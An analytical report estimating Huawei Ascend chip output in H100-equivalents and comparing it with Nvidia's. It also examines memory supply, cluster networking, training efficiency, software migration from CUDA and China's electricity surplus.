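Epoch AI estimated Ascend production by calculating how many chips each source of memory could support. The table gives the results in chips and in H100-equivalents, based on FP8 speed for the 950 and FP16 speed for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably LPDDR from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
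| 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | 880,000 |

Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s, or 3.9 H100s per chip. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is six to seven times as fast at arithmetic, so Nvidia's chips have about 26 times the total computing power. Huawei's share is 3.8%, rising to 6% at the ends of Epoch's uncertainty ranges that most favour Huawei.

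The 910C compares well here because of the switch to FP16. For a lab that trains in FP8 on its H100s, a 910C is equivalent to only 0.39 of an H100, and Huawei's total falls to the equivalent of about 710,000 H100s.

The 950DT is the only chip in the table that Huawei designed mainly for training, and it accounts for 161,000 of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 950DT and 910C together account for about 500,000, or 57%. The 950PR accounts for the other 43%.

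### What Huawei said in the autumn

Huawei admitted when it announced its new roadmap in September that chip supply could not keep up with demand, Peddie reported. In remarks that 金角财经 relayed on 10 October, Eric Xu said that Ascend output was still far from meeting domestic demand and that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to work faster and make more.

The same remarks cast doubt on Epoch's chip mix for 2026, which includes 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT. Xu said that the 950PR was on the market but that volumes were still small. Systems built from the 950DT were still in testing, and he expected volume supply to begin at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

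Timing explains some of this, because Epoch counts production, and a chip that leaves the packaging plant in November can reach a customer in February. But if CXMT starts limited HBM3E production in November or December, as reported, the resulting chips would be finished in spring 2027, assuming Epoch's own five-month lag. For Huawei to have made 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026, CXMT and XMC must have supplied a lot of usable memory earlier, perhaps of an older generation.

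If no 950DTs reach customers in 2026, the year's total drops from 880,000 H100-equivalents to about 720,000. If Huawei also delivers only half of the 950PRs, the total drops to about 530,000, or 2.3% of Nvidia's output. Both scenarios are illustrative because Xu gave no numbers. Still, Epoch's median now looks more like an upper limit on 2026 deliveries than a midpoint.

Deployments of the 910C are easier to reconcile with the estimates. Huawei said in September that it had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C SuperPoDs, which would contain at least 384,000 chips if each has the standard 384. That is a plausible share of the 610,000 chips Epoch estimates Huawei had made by the end of 2025 and any it made in 2026.

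### Why other counts differ

Published figures for Ascend production range from a few hundred thousand to several million, partly because people count different things. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected the logic silicon made in 2025 to be enough for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, or about 2.5 million dies. But they expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 finished chips, 653,000 of them 910Cs, because it lacked the HBM for the rest. Production for the same year could therefore be given as 2.5 million dies, enough silicon for 1.5 million chips, or 0.8 million finished chips. Epoch's figure for finished chips in 2025 is nearly the same, at 800,000.

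The two figures for 2026 differ fivefold, largely because they rest on different assumptions about memory. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast about 300,000 Ascends for 2026, assuming that the foreign HBM would be gone, that smuggling would stop and that every chip would need HBM. Epoch's 1.5 million includes 750,000 chips without HBM and 510,000 that depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. The remaining 240,000, which use Chinese HBM, are close to the SemiAnalysis forecast.

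Even this agreement is partly luck, because Epoch assumes considerably less Chinese HBM for Huawei but spreads it over chips that use fewer stacks. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks and divided them among 910Cs, which take eight each. Epoch's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, which take four each, requires about 1.2 million stacks, including those lost in packaging.

Bloomberg reported a plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, which covers only one model in the Ascend line and looks hard to achieve with the memory available. At eight memory stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 80%, 600,000 910Cs need 6 million stacks. Based on Epoch's estimates, Huawei would have the equivalent of about 4.3 million.

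The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, and Epoch cites this to support its own estimate. The two figures are only partly independent, because half of Epoch's units are 950PRs, and its count of 750,000 for that chip comes from a report of Huawei's own shipping plans. If Huawei was too optimistic about the 950PR, both totals are too high.

### Chinese memory alone, and smuggling

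Without foreign HBM, Huawei would produce much less computing power. Epoch AI models a case in which Huawei uses only HBM from CXMT and XMC and makes no chips with other kinds of memory. In that case, Huawei could make 240,000 950DTs in 2026, equivalent to 121,000 H100s, or about 0.5% of Nvidia's output. By 2028, Huawei would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents, still only about 1% of Nvidia's nearly 100 million.

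Between 2026 and 2028, the gap comes less from memory supply and more from arithmetic per gigabyte. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much arithmetic, making the overall gap nearly 200-fold. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11-fold as CXMT expands, but Nvidia's lead in arithmetic per gigabyte grows to ninefold, so the overall gap is still about 100-fold. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, where its share rises from 1.4% to 3.2%.

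The forecast is based on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers a month CXMT will devote to HBM: 5,000 at the end of 2025, 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers compete for it. It also assumes that XMC will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that all of it will go to Huawei.

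For a model due within about a year, 2027 production matters most. If CXMT ramps up steadily between those year-end rates, and assuming a five-month lag, it would start three to four times as many wafers for 2027's chips as for 2026's. At unchanged yields, that is enough for roughly 800,000 of the 96 GB 950DTs, or about 400,000 H100-equivalents. Better yields would raise the H100-equivalent total. Putting the memory into Ascend 960s would lower it, because a 960 has twice the FP8 speed of a 950DT but about 2.6 to three times the memory. Each gigabyte of HBM in a 960 therefore supports between a quarter and a third less arithmetic.

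Smuggling could add more HBM, and the incentive is strong. At Epoch's figure of $15 per gigabyte, which it considers very conservative, 96 GB of HBM costs $1,440. Reuters reported that HBM from unofficial channels can cost several times the normal price, but even $10,000 of memory would be worth buying if it turned a $12,000 card into a $37,000 one. Huawei could probably afford more HBM than smugglers can find and move without being caught.

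Epoch tests an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers provide. This would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch calls the quantity implausible. Huawei's output would still rise to only about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11% of Nvidia's. But a single lab can train a model without Huawei matching Nvidia's output. Even 100,000 extra 950DTs, which would take about 12 million gigabytes of HBM after packaging losses, could make a real difference if they all went to one lab.

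### Could chips without HBM relieve the shortage?

If HBM is the bottleneck and pre-training depends mainly on arithmetic, Huawei could in principle leave HBM out of its training chips. The 950PR is already close to such a chip. It does arithmetic as fast as the 950DT, and its ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is close to that of the H100, which labs have used to pre-train many large models. Its low bandwidth is therefore less of a handicap in pre-training than it appears next to the 950DT.

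Memory capacity is a separate requirement, and training needs much more of it than inference. Besides the parameters, the chips have to store the gradients (the corrections computed at each step) and the optimizer's running averages. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 terabytes for a model the size of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The intermediate results for the text being processed take additional memory. The 950PR has 128 GB, more than the 96 GB version of the 950DT, so about 350 of them could hold the 45 terabytes, and memory capacity would not be an obstacle for a cluster of tens of thousands.

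Lower bandwidth still slows pre-training somewhat, because not all of the work is large matrix multiplication. Updating the parameters, normalising values and routing tokens to experts involve little arithmetic per byte. Suppose a 950DT spends a fifth of its time on such work. A 950PR has 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth, so that part takes 2.5 times as long and the whole run takes 30% longer. A lab that can't get 950DTs might well accept the longer run.

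Reinforcement learning is harder to move to the 950PR, because memory bandwidth limits how fast the model can generate its attempts, and the 950PR could be 2.5 times slower at this than the 950DT. Patel and colleagues judged slower kinds of memory unsuitable for leading language models because of this limit and the demands of large-scale inference. Their objection applies much more to post-training and serving users than to pre-training, so a lab could pre-train on 950PRs and save its HBM chips for the later stages.

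Huawei launched the 950PR as part of an inference product, according to DIGITIMES's *Huawei's Ascend 950PR debuts with nearly 3x H20 performance*. The chip's networking may be less of a barrier to training than that suggests. Huawei said in September that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs were in commercial use at scale, while Xu said the 950DT versions were still being tested. If both statements are accurate, the SuperPoDs already in use presumably contain 950PRs, which would mean Huawei can join those chips into large clusters.

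Supply is the more serious difficulty. The 950PR leaves out HBM, but Xu still described its volumes as small seven months after its launch, so HBM is probably not the only thing limiting Huawei's output. The chip's price has risen by about a third since the start of the year, from roughly 60,000 yuan to more than 80,000, according to 金角财经. Neither fact shows the cause, which could be SMIC's output of logic dies, packaging or the cost of ordinary memory. Leaving out HBM avoids only the HBM constraint, and a 950PR still uses as much of SMIC's scarce capacity as a 950DT does.

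## How Ascend chips are joined into clusters and kept running

Huawei makes up for weak chips partly by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system can connect up to 8,192 Ascends on one fast network, while a standard Nvidia rack has 72 chips. But connecting chips doesn't keep them all busy. In a training run that Huawei published in 2025, about 6,000 Ascends reportedly delivered 30% of their combined peak speed, before subtracting any time lost to failures.

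### Why every chip waits for the slowest

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text, calculate how every parameter should change, combine their results and update the model. The next step uses the updated parameters, so no chip can start it until every chip has finished the current one.

Liao (2026), in *Many Processors, Still One Computer*, gives the standard formula for programs of this kind (Liao Heng is chief scientist of HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm):

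time per step = slowest chip's calculation + data exchanged / network speed + time to synchronise

The first term depends on the slowest chip. In the 6,000-chip run that *Pangu Ultra MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes, a step took 17.2 seconds. If one chip had needed 10% longer, each step could have taken up to 18.9 seconds. The cluster would then have lost 9% of its output, the equivalent of switching off 545 chips. A mixture-of-experts model can cause such delays even when all the hardware works, because a chip that holds a popular expert receives more tokens than the rest.

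A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so labs also divide the work within each step, usually in several ways at once. Liao describes how often each method makes the chips exchange data and how far apart they can be:

| Method | What a chip works on | What the chips exchange | Tolerance of distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | A slice of each large matrix | Partial results, many times per layer | Lowest |
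| Expert parallelism | Some of the experts | Tokens, sent to their experts and back | Low if many chips share a link, because traffic comes in bursts |
| Pipeline parallelism | A group of consecutive layers | Intermediate results, passed to the next group | High enough to work across racks |
| Data parallelism | Its own share of the text | Parameter corrections, once per step | Highest; can span data halls |

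### CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's 72-chip rack

A scale-up domain is a group of chips connected by a system's fastest network. Nvidia's is one rack, the NVL72. In the Blackwell version, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the others, and all 72 can do so at once without slowing each other down, according to Epoch AI. Inside the rack, Nvidia uses copper cables, which work only over short distances. Traffic leaving the rack uses a separate network that carries 100 gigabytes per second per chip, one-ninth as much.

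Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes 48 servers with eight chips each. Copper links within racks and optical fibre between them let any chip send data to any other at 400 gigabytes per second, even when all the chips are sending at once.

An Nvidia Blackwell chip therefore exchanges data with the 71 other chips in its rack more than twice as fast as a 910C does with any other chip. But a 910C exchanges data with chips in other racks of its system four times as fast as a Blackwell chip does with chips outside its rack. CloudMatrix also holds 49 terabytes of HBM, while a rack of 72 B300s holds about 21. The drawback is that CloudMatrix needs five times as many chips, plus more switches and optical modules, which use power and floor space and can fail.

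Huawei had shipped more than 300 of these systems by September 2025, according to Huawei (2025). By summer 2026 the total was above 750, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. It had passed 1,000 by September 2026.

### What distant chips lose in the Atlas 950

The Atlas 950 SuperPoD is much larger but lacks full bandwidth between every pair of chips. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a group of 1,024, and another layer of switches connects eight groups into the full 8,192. Neighbouring chips have their own short connections, while traffic between distant chips passes through links shared with many other chips.

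Huawei lists a bandwidth of 1 terabyte per second per chip. Epoch AI points out that this is how fast a chip can send data into the network, not necessarily how fast the data reaches a particular distant chip. Suppose the links leaving a 1,024-chip group could carry a quarter of what its chips can send. A few chips could still send data to another group at the full terabyte per second each, but if all 1,024 sent data at once, each would get 250 gigabytes per second. Huawei hasn't published the real ratio, or the total bandwidth between one half of the system and the other.

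中国经济网's *华为开创AI时代计算架构* (2026) quotes Eric Xu as saying in September that Huawei's links between racks reach up to 800 gigabytes per second, while Nvidia's latest rack drops from 1,800 inside to 200 outside. Xu's Nvidia figures are twice Epoch's for Blackwell, so he may have counted both directions, in which case Huawei's 800 would be 400 each way. If he counted the same way for both companies, Huawei's links between racks are still four times as fast as Nvidia's. Huawei's figure is a maximum, though, and the speed could be lower when the network is busy.

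How much the shared links matter depends on how a lab divides its model across chips. The Pangu Ultra MoE run, for example, processed about 25 million tokens per step. The model represents each token as 7,680 numbers and sends it to eight experts in nearly every layer. At two bytes per number and about 60 layers, sending tokens to their experts and back in both the forward and backward passes would create roughly 120 gigabytes of traffic per chip per step, compared with about 6 gigabytes for the parameter corrections.

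At 100 gigabytes per second, the expert traffic would take 1.2 seconds and the corrections 0.06 seconds. If congestion cut each chip's share to 10 gigabytes per second, the corrections would take 0.6 seconds of a 17.2-second step, but the expert traffic would take 12 seconds. Chips can reduce the delay by calculating while data is in transit, though hardly by all 12 seconds. A lab that trains on an Atlas 950 therefore has a strong reason to keep each set of experts within a rack or a 1,024-chip group and use the distant links mainly for data parallelism.

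Huawei's engineers did something similar on their older cluster, where fast links connected only chips within the same server. They first copied tokens between servers and then distributed them to experts inside each server. This cut the copies of each token sent between servers from eight to three.

Inference can spread experts more widely. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1 with one expert on each of 320 dies. That takes 160 chips, more than fit in two Nvidia racks. Their system generated more tokens per unit of peak computing power than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. The comparison comes from Huawei and one of its partners, and it covers only inference, in which each exchange moves far less data than in training.

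*UB-Mesh* (2025), which describes the network design behind the Atlas 950, reports a more favourable result for training. It claims that the design achieves similar training performance to a conventional network with full bandwidth everywhere, at about half the system cost. It also reports at least 95% linearity on several training tasks, meaning that throughput grows almost in proportion to the number of chips. This too is Huawei's own evaluation, and it appeared more than a year before Huawei first showed the hardware publicly.

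Weaker chips put less strain on a network. An Ascend 950 has 1 terabyte per second of network bandwidth for 1 PFLOPS of FP8 arithmetic, while Nvidia's B300 has 0.9 terabytes per second for 4.5 PFLOPS. The Ascend therefore has five times as much bandwidth relative to its arithmetic, so Huawei can lose much of that bandwidth to shared links before its chips wait longer for data than Nvidia's do.

### Has the Atlas 950 shipped?

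Huawei first showed a working 1,024-chip system, the smaller version of its Ascend 950 SuperPoD, in public in July 2026. In September it said that Ascend 950 SuperPoDs had entered commercial use. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to rent out 1,024-chip clusters from 30 September in China and from 30 November elsewhere. At peak FP8 speed, one such cluster equals about 520 H100s.

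None of these announcements describes a customer using all 8,192 chips as one system. The training version, built from 950DTs, was still being tested in September. Xu called the training results so far "pretty good", according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (2026), but gave no numbers.

### The architecture for a million processors

At the same September event, Huawei presented Peerium, an architecture that it says can make a million processors work as one computer. According to Liao, it repeats the cycle of calculating, exchanging and synchronising at every level of the machine, from the chip package to the data hall. Small groups of neighbouring chips synchronise often, and the whole machine does so rarely. In a conventional design with one synchronisation barrier for all the chips, every chip has to wait for the farthest one.

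Peerium depends on UnifiedBus, Huawei's protocol for links at every distance. Nvidia uses one protocol inside the rack and another outside it. Liao told journalists that translating between them takes on the order of a microsecond, while UnifiedBus passes data from the inner network to the outer one in about 150 nanoseconds. The shorter delay would help most with small, frequent messages, but it wouldn't add bandwidth to a crowded link.

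Huawei had already announced a cluster of more than a million Ascend 960 chips in September 2025. According to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), a copy of Huawei's press release, a standard two-tier network can connect 512,000 chips by joining many Atlas 960E SuperPoDs, a new system with 4,096 chips each. Connecting a million chips requires a more complex layout.

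(The release also clears up a doubt about the chip itself. It gives the 960E 16 EFLOPS in FP4, or 3.9 PFLOPS per chip, and Xu said the 960's specifications had not changed since 2025. The reports of doubled FP4 speed therefore look doubtful.)

The largest cluster that Huawei says it is deploying and testing has 256,000 Ascend 950s. At full size, it would match about 129,000 H100s in peak FP8 speed. Live Science's *Computing architecture could make a million AI chips work as one* gives a figure of 200,000 chips for Colossus, the Nvidia-based cluster of Elon Musk's AI company. Filling Huawei's cluster with 950DTs would take 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI estimated for 2026. Volume supply of the 950DT is only about to start, so the cluster is probably far from complete or relies heavily on the 950PR.

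Liao justified the size by citing the power available at a single site and the models of 10 trillion to 40 trillion parameters that six or seven Chinese labs will want to train over the next two years. Memory alone wouldn't require so many chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a 40-trillion-parameter model takes 640 terabytes, not counting intermediate results, and the 8,192 950DTs in one SuperPoD have 786 terabytes at 96 GB each. A lab would need the other 30 or so SuperPoDs for speed.

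### From peak speed to delivered speed

Two percentages turn a cluster's peak speed into the speed that matters for a training schedule. Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of peak arithmetic speed that goes into the model's own calculations while the run is going. Waiting for data, waiting for slower chips and repeating calculations to save memory all reduce it. Productive time is the share of the calendar in which the run makes lasting progress. It excludes restarts and work that a failure has wiped out. The calculation is:

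delivered speed = number of chips × peak speed per chip × MFU × productive time

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) assumes an MFU of 30% for Ascend and productive time of 40% to 75%. On those assumptions, 50,000 Ascend 950DTs with a combined peak of 50 EFLOPS in FP8 would deliver 6 to 11 EFLOPS, or 12% to 22.5% of the peak.

The 30% comes from Huawei's published run, but the range for productive time is an assumption, though evidence from Nvidia clusters suggests it's plausible. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,000 Nvidia chips, the run stopped 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, calculates that failures at that rate would waste 19% of the time even if the lab saved the state of the run every 30 minutes. That is about 34 minutes per failure, of which an average of 15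 would be work lost since the last save and about 19 would be spent restarting.

Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. If chips failed at the Llama rate, a 50,000-chip run would stop about once an hour. Losing 34 minutes each time would leave 43% of the time productive, and saving every 10 minutes would raise that to about 60%. A single run on 256,000 chips would stop every 12 minutes, which is less than the restart time, so it could make no progress without much faster recovery. Ascend clusters could do better or worse. Their many optical modules are an extra source of failures, but Huawei says the 960E's new optical parts double the time between faults.

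Xu said that a single chip failing or slowing down can cause huge losses in training, and that Huawei's SuperPoDs raise MFU substantially, but he gave no figure. Huawei has also claimed 70% fewer daily training failures and 1.5 times better hardware utilization, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that it gave no baseline for either claim. More encouragingly, Meituan reported that its LongCat 2.0 run on more than 50,000 domestic chips finished without a rollback, though it didn't publish its failure rate or the time it lost.

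The two percentages can also overlap. FFTrainer counts time lost to failures as lower MFU. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham count communication delays as lost productive time, but an MFU measured on a real run already includes those delays. Multiplying the two percentages could therefore count the same loss twice and make Ascend look worse than it is.

### Huawei's own training runs

Pangu Ultra MoE has 718 billion parameters and uses 39 billion of them for each token. Huawei's team began with an MFU of 18.9% on about 4,000 chips and reached 30.0% on about 6,000. Part of the gain came from reducing idle time in the pipeline. When a cluster handles layers in sequence, the later groups of chips are idle at the start of a step and the earlier ones at the end. The team cut this idle time from 19% to 10.5% by giving each group two smaller, separate sets of layers instead of one large one.

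They also designed the model to suit the chip. Before training, they simulated about 10,000 combinations of layer count, width and number of experts on the Ascend 910B and picked one that ran fast. Other labs can do this for a new model, but it doesn't help much in moving an existing design from Nvidia hardware.

Token throughput gives a rough check on the 30% figure. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. At 1.46 million tokens per second and 39 billion active parameters, the cluster did about 340 PFLOPS of useful arithmetic. That works out to 0.057 PFLOPS per chip, only 14% of the roughly 0.4 PFLOPS listed earlier for the 910B.

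The six-operation rule leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which measures MFU on Ascend for two much smaller models, counts every operation and finds that attention makes up 26.5% of the arithmetic in one of them. A similar share in Pangu Ultra MoE would raise the result to about 19%. The rest of the difference is probably because Huawei's team divided by a lower peak speed or counted more operations as useful. Whatever the reason, multiplying 30% by 0.4 PFLOPS would overstate what these chips delivered by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.

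*Pangu Ultra* (2025), also by Huawei's Pangu Team, reports a much higher MFU, over 50%, for a different model trained on 8,192 Ascends. That model is dense, so every token uses all 135 billion parameters, and there are no experts to balance and no expert traffic. Since most large Chinese models now use a mixture-of-experts design, the 30% is the better guide to what a lab could expect.

But that figure may be out of date for the 950DT. Pangu Ultra MoE was trained on a cluster in which only chips in the same server shared the fastest links, and the team spent much of its effort working around that. A SuperPoD should reduce the problem, but the size of the improvement is a guess until Huawei or a customer publishes an MFU for a large training run on the 950DT.

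### Moving from CUDA to CANN

Most AI researchers write models in PyTorch, a programming library that hides the details of the chip. Each PyTorch operation runs as a kernel, a small program tuned to particular hardware. Nvidia and its users have spent years writing and debugging fast kernels for CUDA. A lab that moves to Ascend can often keep its PyTorch code, but it has to replace any kernels it wrote for Nvidia, retune how the chips exchange data and check that the results match those from Nvidia chips. Small errors in low-precision arithmetic can spoil a training run, as can faults in the compiler, which turns code into chip instructions.

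The chips' different designs also create extra work for developers. The matrix unit in the older Ascends multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, so the Pangu team made the model's dimensions multiples of 256 to use it fully. DeepSeek trains its models in FP8, which the 910C doesn't support, so it has had to convert them to an 8-bit integer format to run them on that chip. The 950 supports FP8, so it doesn't require this conversion.

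Liao accepts that software was Ascend's main barrier two years ago but argues that this barrier has since shrunk a lot. He says efficient modern models need very large custom kernels, so leading labs already write their own in newer languages and rely less on CUDA's ready-made ones. Liao's employer sells the alternative, but his argument is reasonable for a lab with a strong team of kernel programmers. It is weaker for a smaller lab that depends on code others have written for CUDA.

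CANN could also improve through use. Epoch AI attributes much of Nvidia's software lead to feedback from leading labs, which push the hardware to its limits and report the bottlenecks they find. Nvidia then fixes these in software or in the next chip. Chinese labs have good reasons to do the same for Huawei, since they are short of computing power and often publish their designs anyway. Huawei has made CANN open source, and 陶 reported that the project had more than 3,500 active developers a month by August 2026.

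Epoch still considers CANN years behind CUDA. The chip shortage slows CANN's progress, because labs can't find the problems that arise in a 50,000-chip training run without a cluster that large. If 950DTs don't arrive in volume until early 2027, labs will do much of this debugging in the same months they would need to train a frontier model.

### DeepSeek's failed R2 run

The main documented failure on Ascend is DeepSeek's 2025 attempt to train R2, the planned successor to its R1 reasoning model. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

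Huawei published both Pangu papers in the spring of the same year, so thousands of Ascends could evidently complete a large training run by then. But the Pangu team worked for Huawei and had chosen its model to fit the chips, while DeepSeek had built its models and code around Nvidia hardware. This difference fits Epoch's view that immature software was the problem, although unreliable hardware or a lack of time could also have been to blame.

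R2's failure is weaker evidence about 2027 because the 950 is easier to program than the chips available in 2025, and DeepSeek's engineers have since worked with Ascend for more than a year. Still, the failure shows that a capable lab can lose months moving to Ascend, even with Huawei's direct help. A lab with a one-year deadline would be wise to keep enough Nvidia chips to fall back on.

### Are four Ascends worth one Nvidia chip?

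In July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions during the company's first institutional funding round. In a leaked transcript, he reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell (B-series) chips.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested this four-to-one ratio with their own model of the hardware. They found it fair for inference, if anything slightly unfavorable to Huawei. They estimate that a GB300, the system version of the B300, generates tokens 2.9 to 3.3 times as fast as a 950DT, and that it has eight to ten times the training performance of a 950DT or a 910C.

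The B300's peak FP8 speed is 4.5 times the 950DT's, so a training ratio of eight to ten means Nvidia's systems convert about twice the share of their peak speed into training progress. This difference is believable given Nvidia's better software, but it is the least certain part of the estimate. It is based on one published MFU from an older Ascend chip and an assumed range for productive time, and it may count communication delays twice. If a 950DT cluster used the same share of its peak speed as an Nvidia cluster, the ratio would fall to 4.5, close to Liang's figure.

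DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would be worth about 4,000 Blackwell chips for serving users and for generating attempts in reinforcement learning. For pre-training, they would be worth only 1,600 to 2,000, based on the estimate that one Blackwell matches eight to ten Ascends.

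## Whether plentiful electricity makes up for weaker chips

China has far more electricity available for AI than Huawei's chips can use. The 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI estimated for 2026 would together draw about 2.2 GW, while the average power use of China's internet data services grew by about 3.5 GW in a year. Spare power can therefore do little to help a Chinese lab over the next twelve months. It could matter more towards 2030 if grid problems slow American data centres and China is by then making many times more chips.

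### The argument for substitution

Less efficient chips need more energy for the same calculation, but a country with surplus power can run more of them. Yew and Wen (2026) argued in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the AI gap with the United States. Chow, in *US AI dominance vulnerable to China amid long-term ‘structural challenges’, scholar says*, reported on a paper in which Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors argue that China could end American dominance of AI within 10 to 20 years, partly because of its lead in energy.

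*Why China Is Winning the AI Race on Energy, Not Chips* (2026), a blog post by the software company NineTwoThree, makes the argument more bluntly. The company argues that a country with poor chips can use more of them or write more efficient code, but can't make up for power plants and transmission lines that haven't been built. It says an American data centre has to wait for a grid connection, a regulator and a dozen parties who can refuse, while a Chinese one needs only the approval of a ministry that has already agreed.

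The best numbers for this case come from *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Rhodium Group. It estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 GW of data centres, more than double its projection for the United States. China has recently added about 100 GW of coal capacity a year, and most of its coal plants run well under half the time, so much of that power could come from running existing plants for more hours. The United States, by contrast, faces equipment backlogs, long queues for grid connections and slow permitting.

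Official Chinese figures also suggest a surplus. National electricity use set records in July and August 2026, yet coal plants generated 4.0% and 4.6% less in those months than a year earlier, according to the National Energy Administration's briefing of 30 October. The agency said supply was ample everywhere.

### Capacity added and electricity delivered

| Period | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
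| 2025 | about 550 GW added | 53 GW added, batteries included |
| 2026 | about 250 GW added, January to September | 86 GW planned for the full year, batteries included |

The Chinese figure for 2025 comes from the annual report of the China Electricity Council, an industry body, which appears in translation as Webull's *China Telecommunication Union*. The 2026 figure is calculated from Yicai's report of the October briefing, which put new renewable capacity at 180 GW, or 71.7% of all additions. The American figures come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026).

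China added about ten times as much capacity as the United States in 2025. Its lead is probably smaller this year. If China keeps up the pace of the first nine months, it will add about 330 GW, just under four times what American developers plan. But American developers tend to add less than they plan. In August 2025 they planned to add 64 GW that year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration (2025), which was 11 GW more than they ended up adding.

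These are nameplate figures, the most that each plant can produce. Solar panels produce nothing at night and wind turbines often stand still. In 2025 wind and solar made up 47.3% of China's capacity but only 22% of its output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). Total output was 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours, so wind and solar produced about 266 GW on average, or 16% of their nameplate capacity of roughly 1,600 GW.

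China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, according to pv magazine India's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026). At a 16% capacity factor, this would deliver about 70 GW on average. That is more than the total nameplate capacity the United States added, some of it batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

In 2026, China's generating capacity again grew faster than its electricity use. Capacity at the end of October was 10.9% higher than a year earlier, while electricity use over the first ten months rose 3.7%. The average plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 full-power hours in those ten months, 214 fewer than in the same period of 2025, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026). That is a third of the 7,296 hours available. Much of the new solar and wind capacity is evidently replacing coal power, and the idled coal plants may be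 more useful than the new solar panels to a data centre that runs day and night.

The surplus electricity isn't always where the computing is. Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* explains that China steers computing that can wait to its central and western regions and keeps time-sensitive services in the east. The west is well suited to training, since no user is waiting for an answer, but less suited to serving a chatbot to people in Shanghai. Despite the surplus, Chinese industry experts see mounting pressure on the grid from data centres. They advise moving non-urgent computing to hours when renewable power is abundant, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026).

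### How much energy an Ascend cluster uses

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascends in about 42 CloudMatrix 384 systems would draw 23 MW. That is about 550 kW per system and 1.4 kW per chip, counting the processors, switches and optical links around the chips. NineTwoThree says a CloudMatrix system draws nearly four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which implies about 140 kW for the rack, or 1.9 kW per chip. Each Ascend therefore draws less power than a Blackwell chip, but Huawei needs many more of them.

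CloudMatrix also does more arithmetic than the rack of Nvidia GB200 chips, so its energy per operation is less than four times as high. Goujon and colleagues put it at 2.5 times. Most of this gap comes from the chips themselves. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives the 910C's efficiency as about 1.1 trillion FP16 operations per joule, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 2.25 trillion for Nvidia's B200, which makes the B200 about twice as efficient as the 910C. The rest of the gap presumably comes from CloudMatrix's extra switches and optical links.

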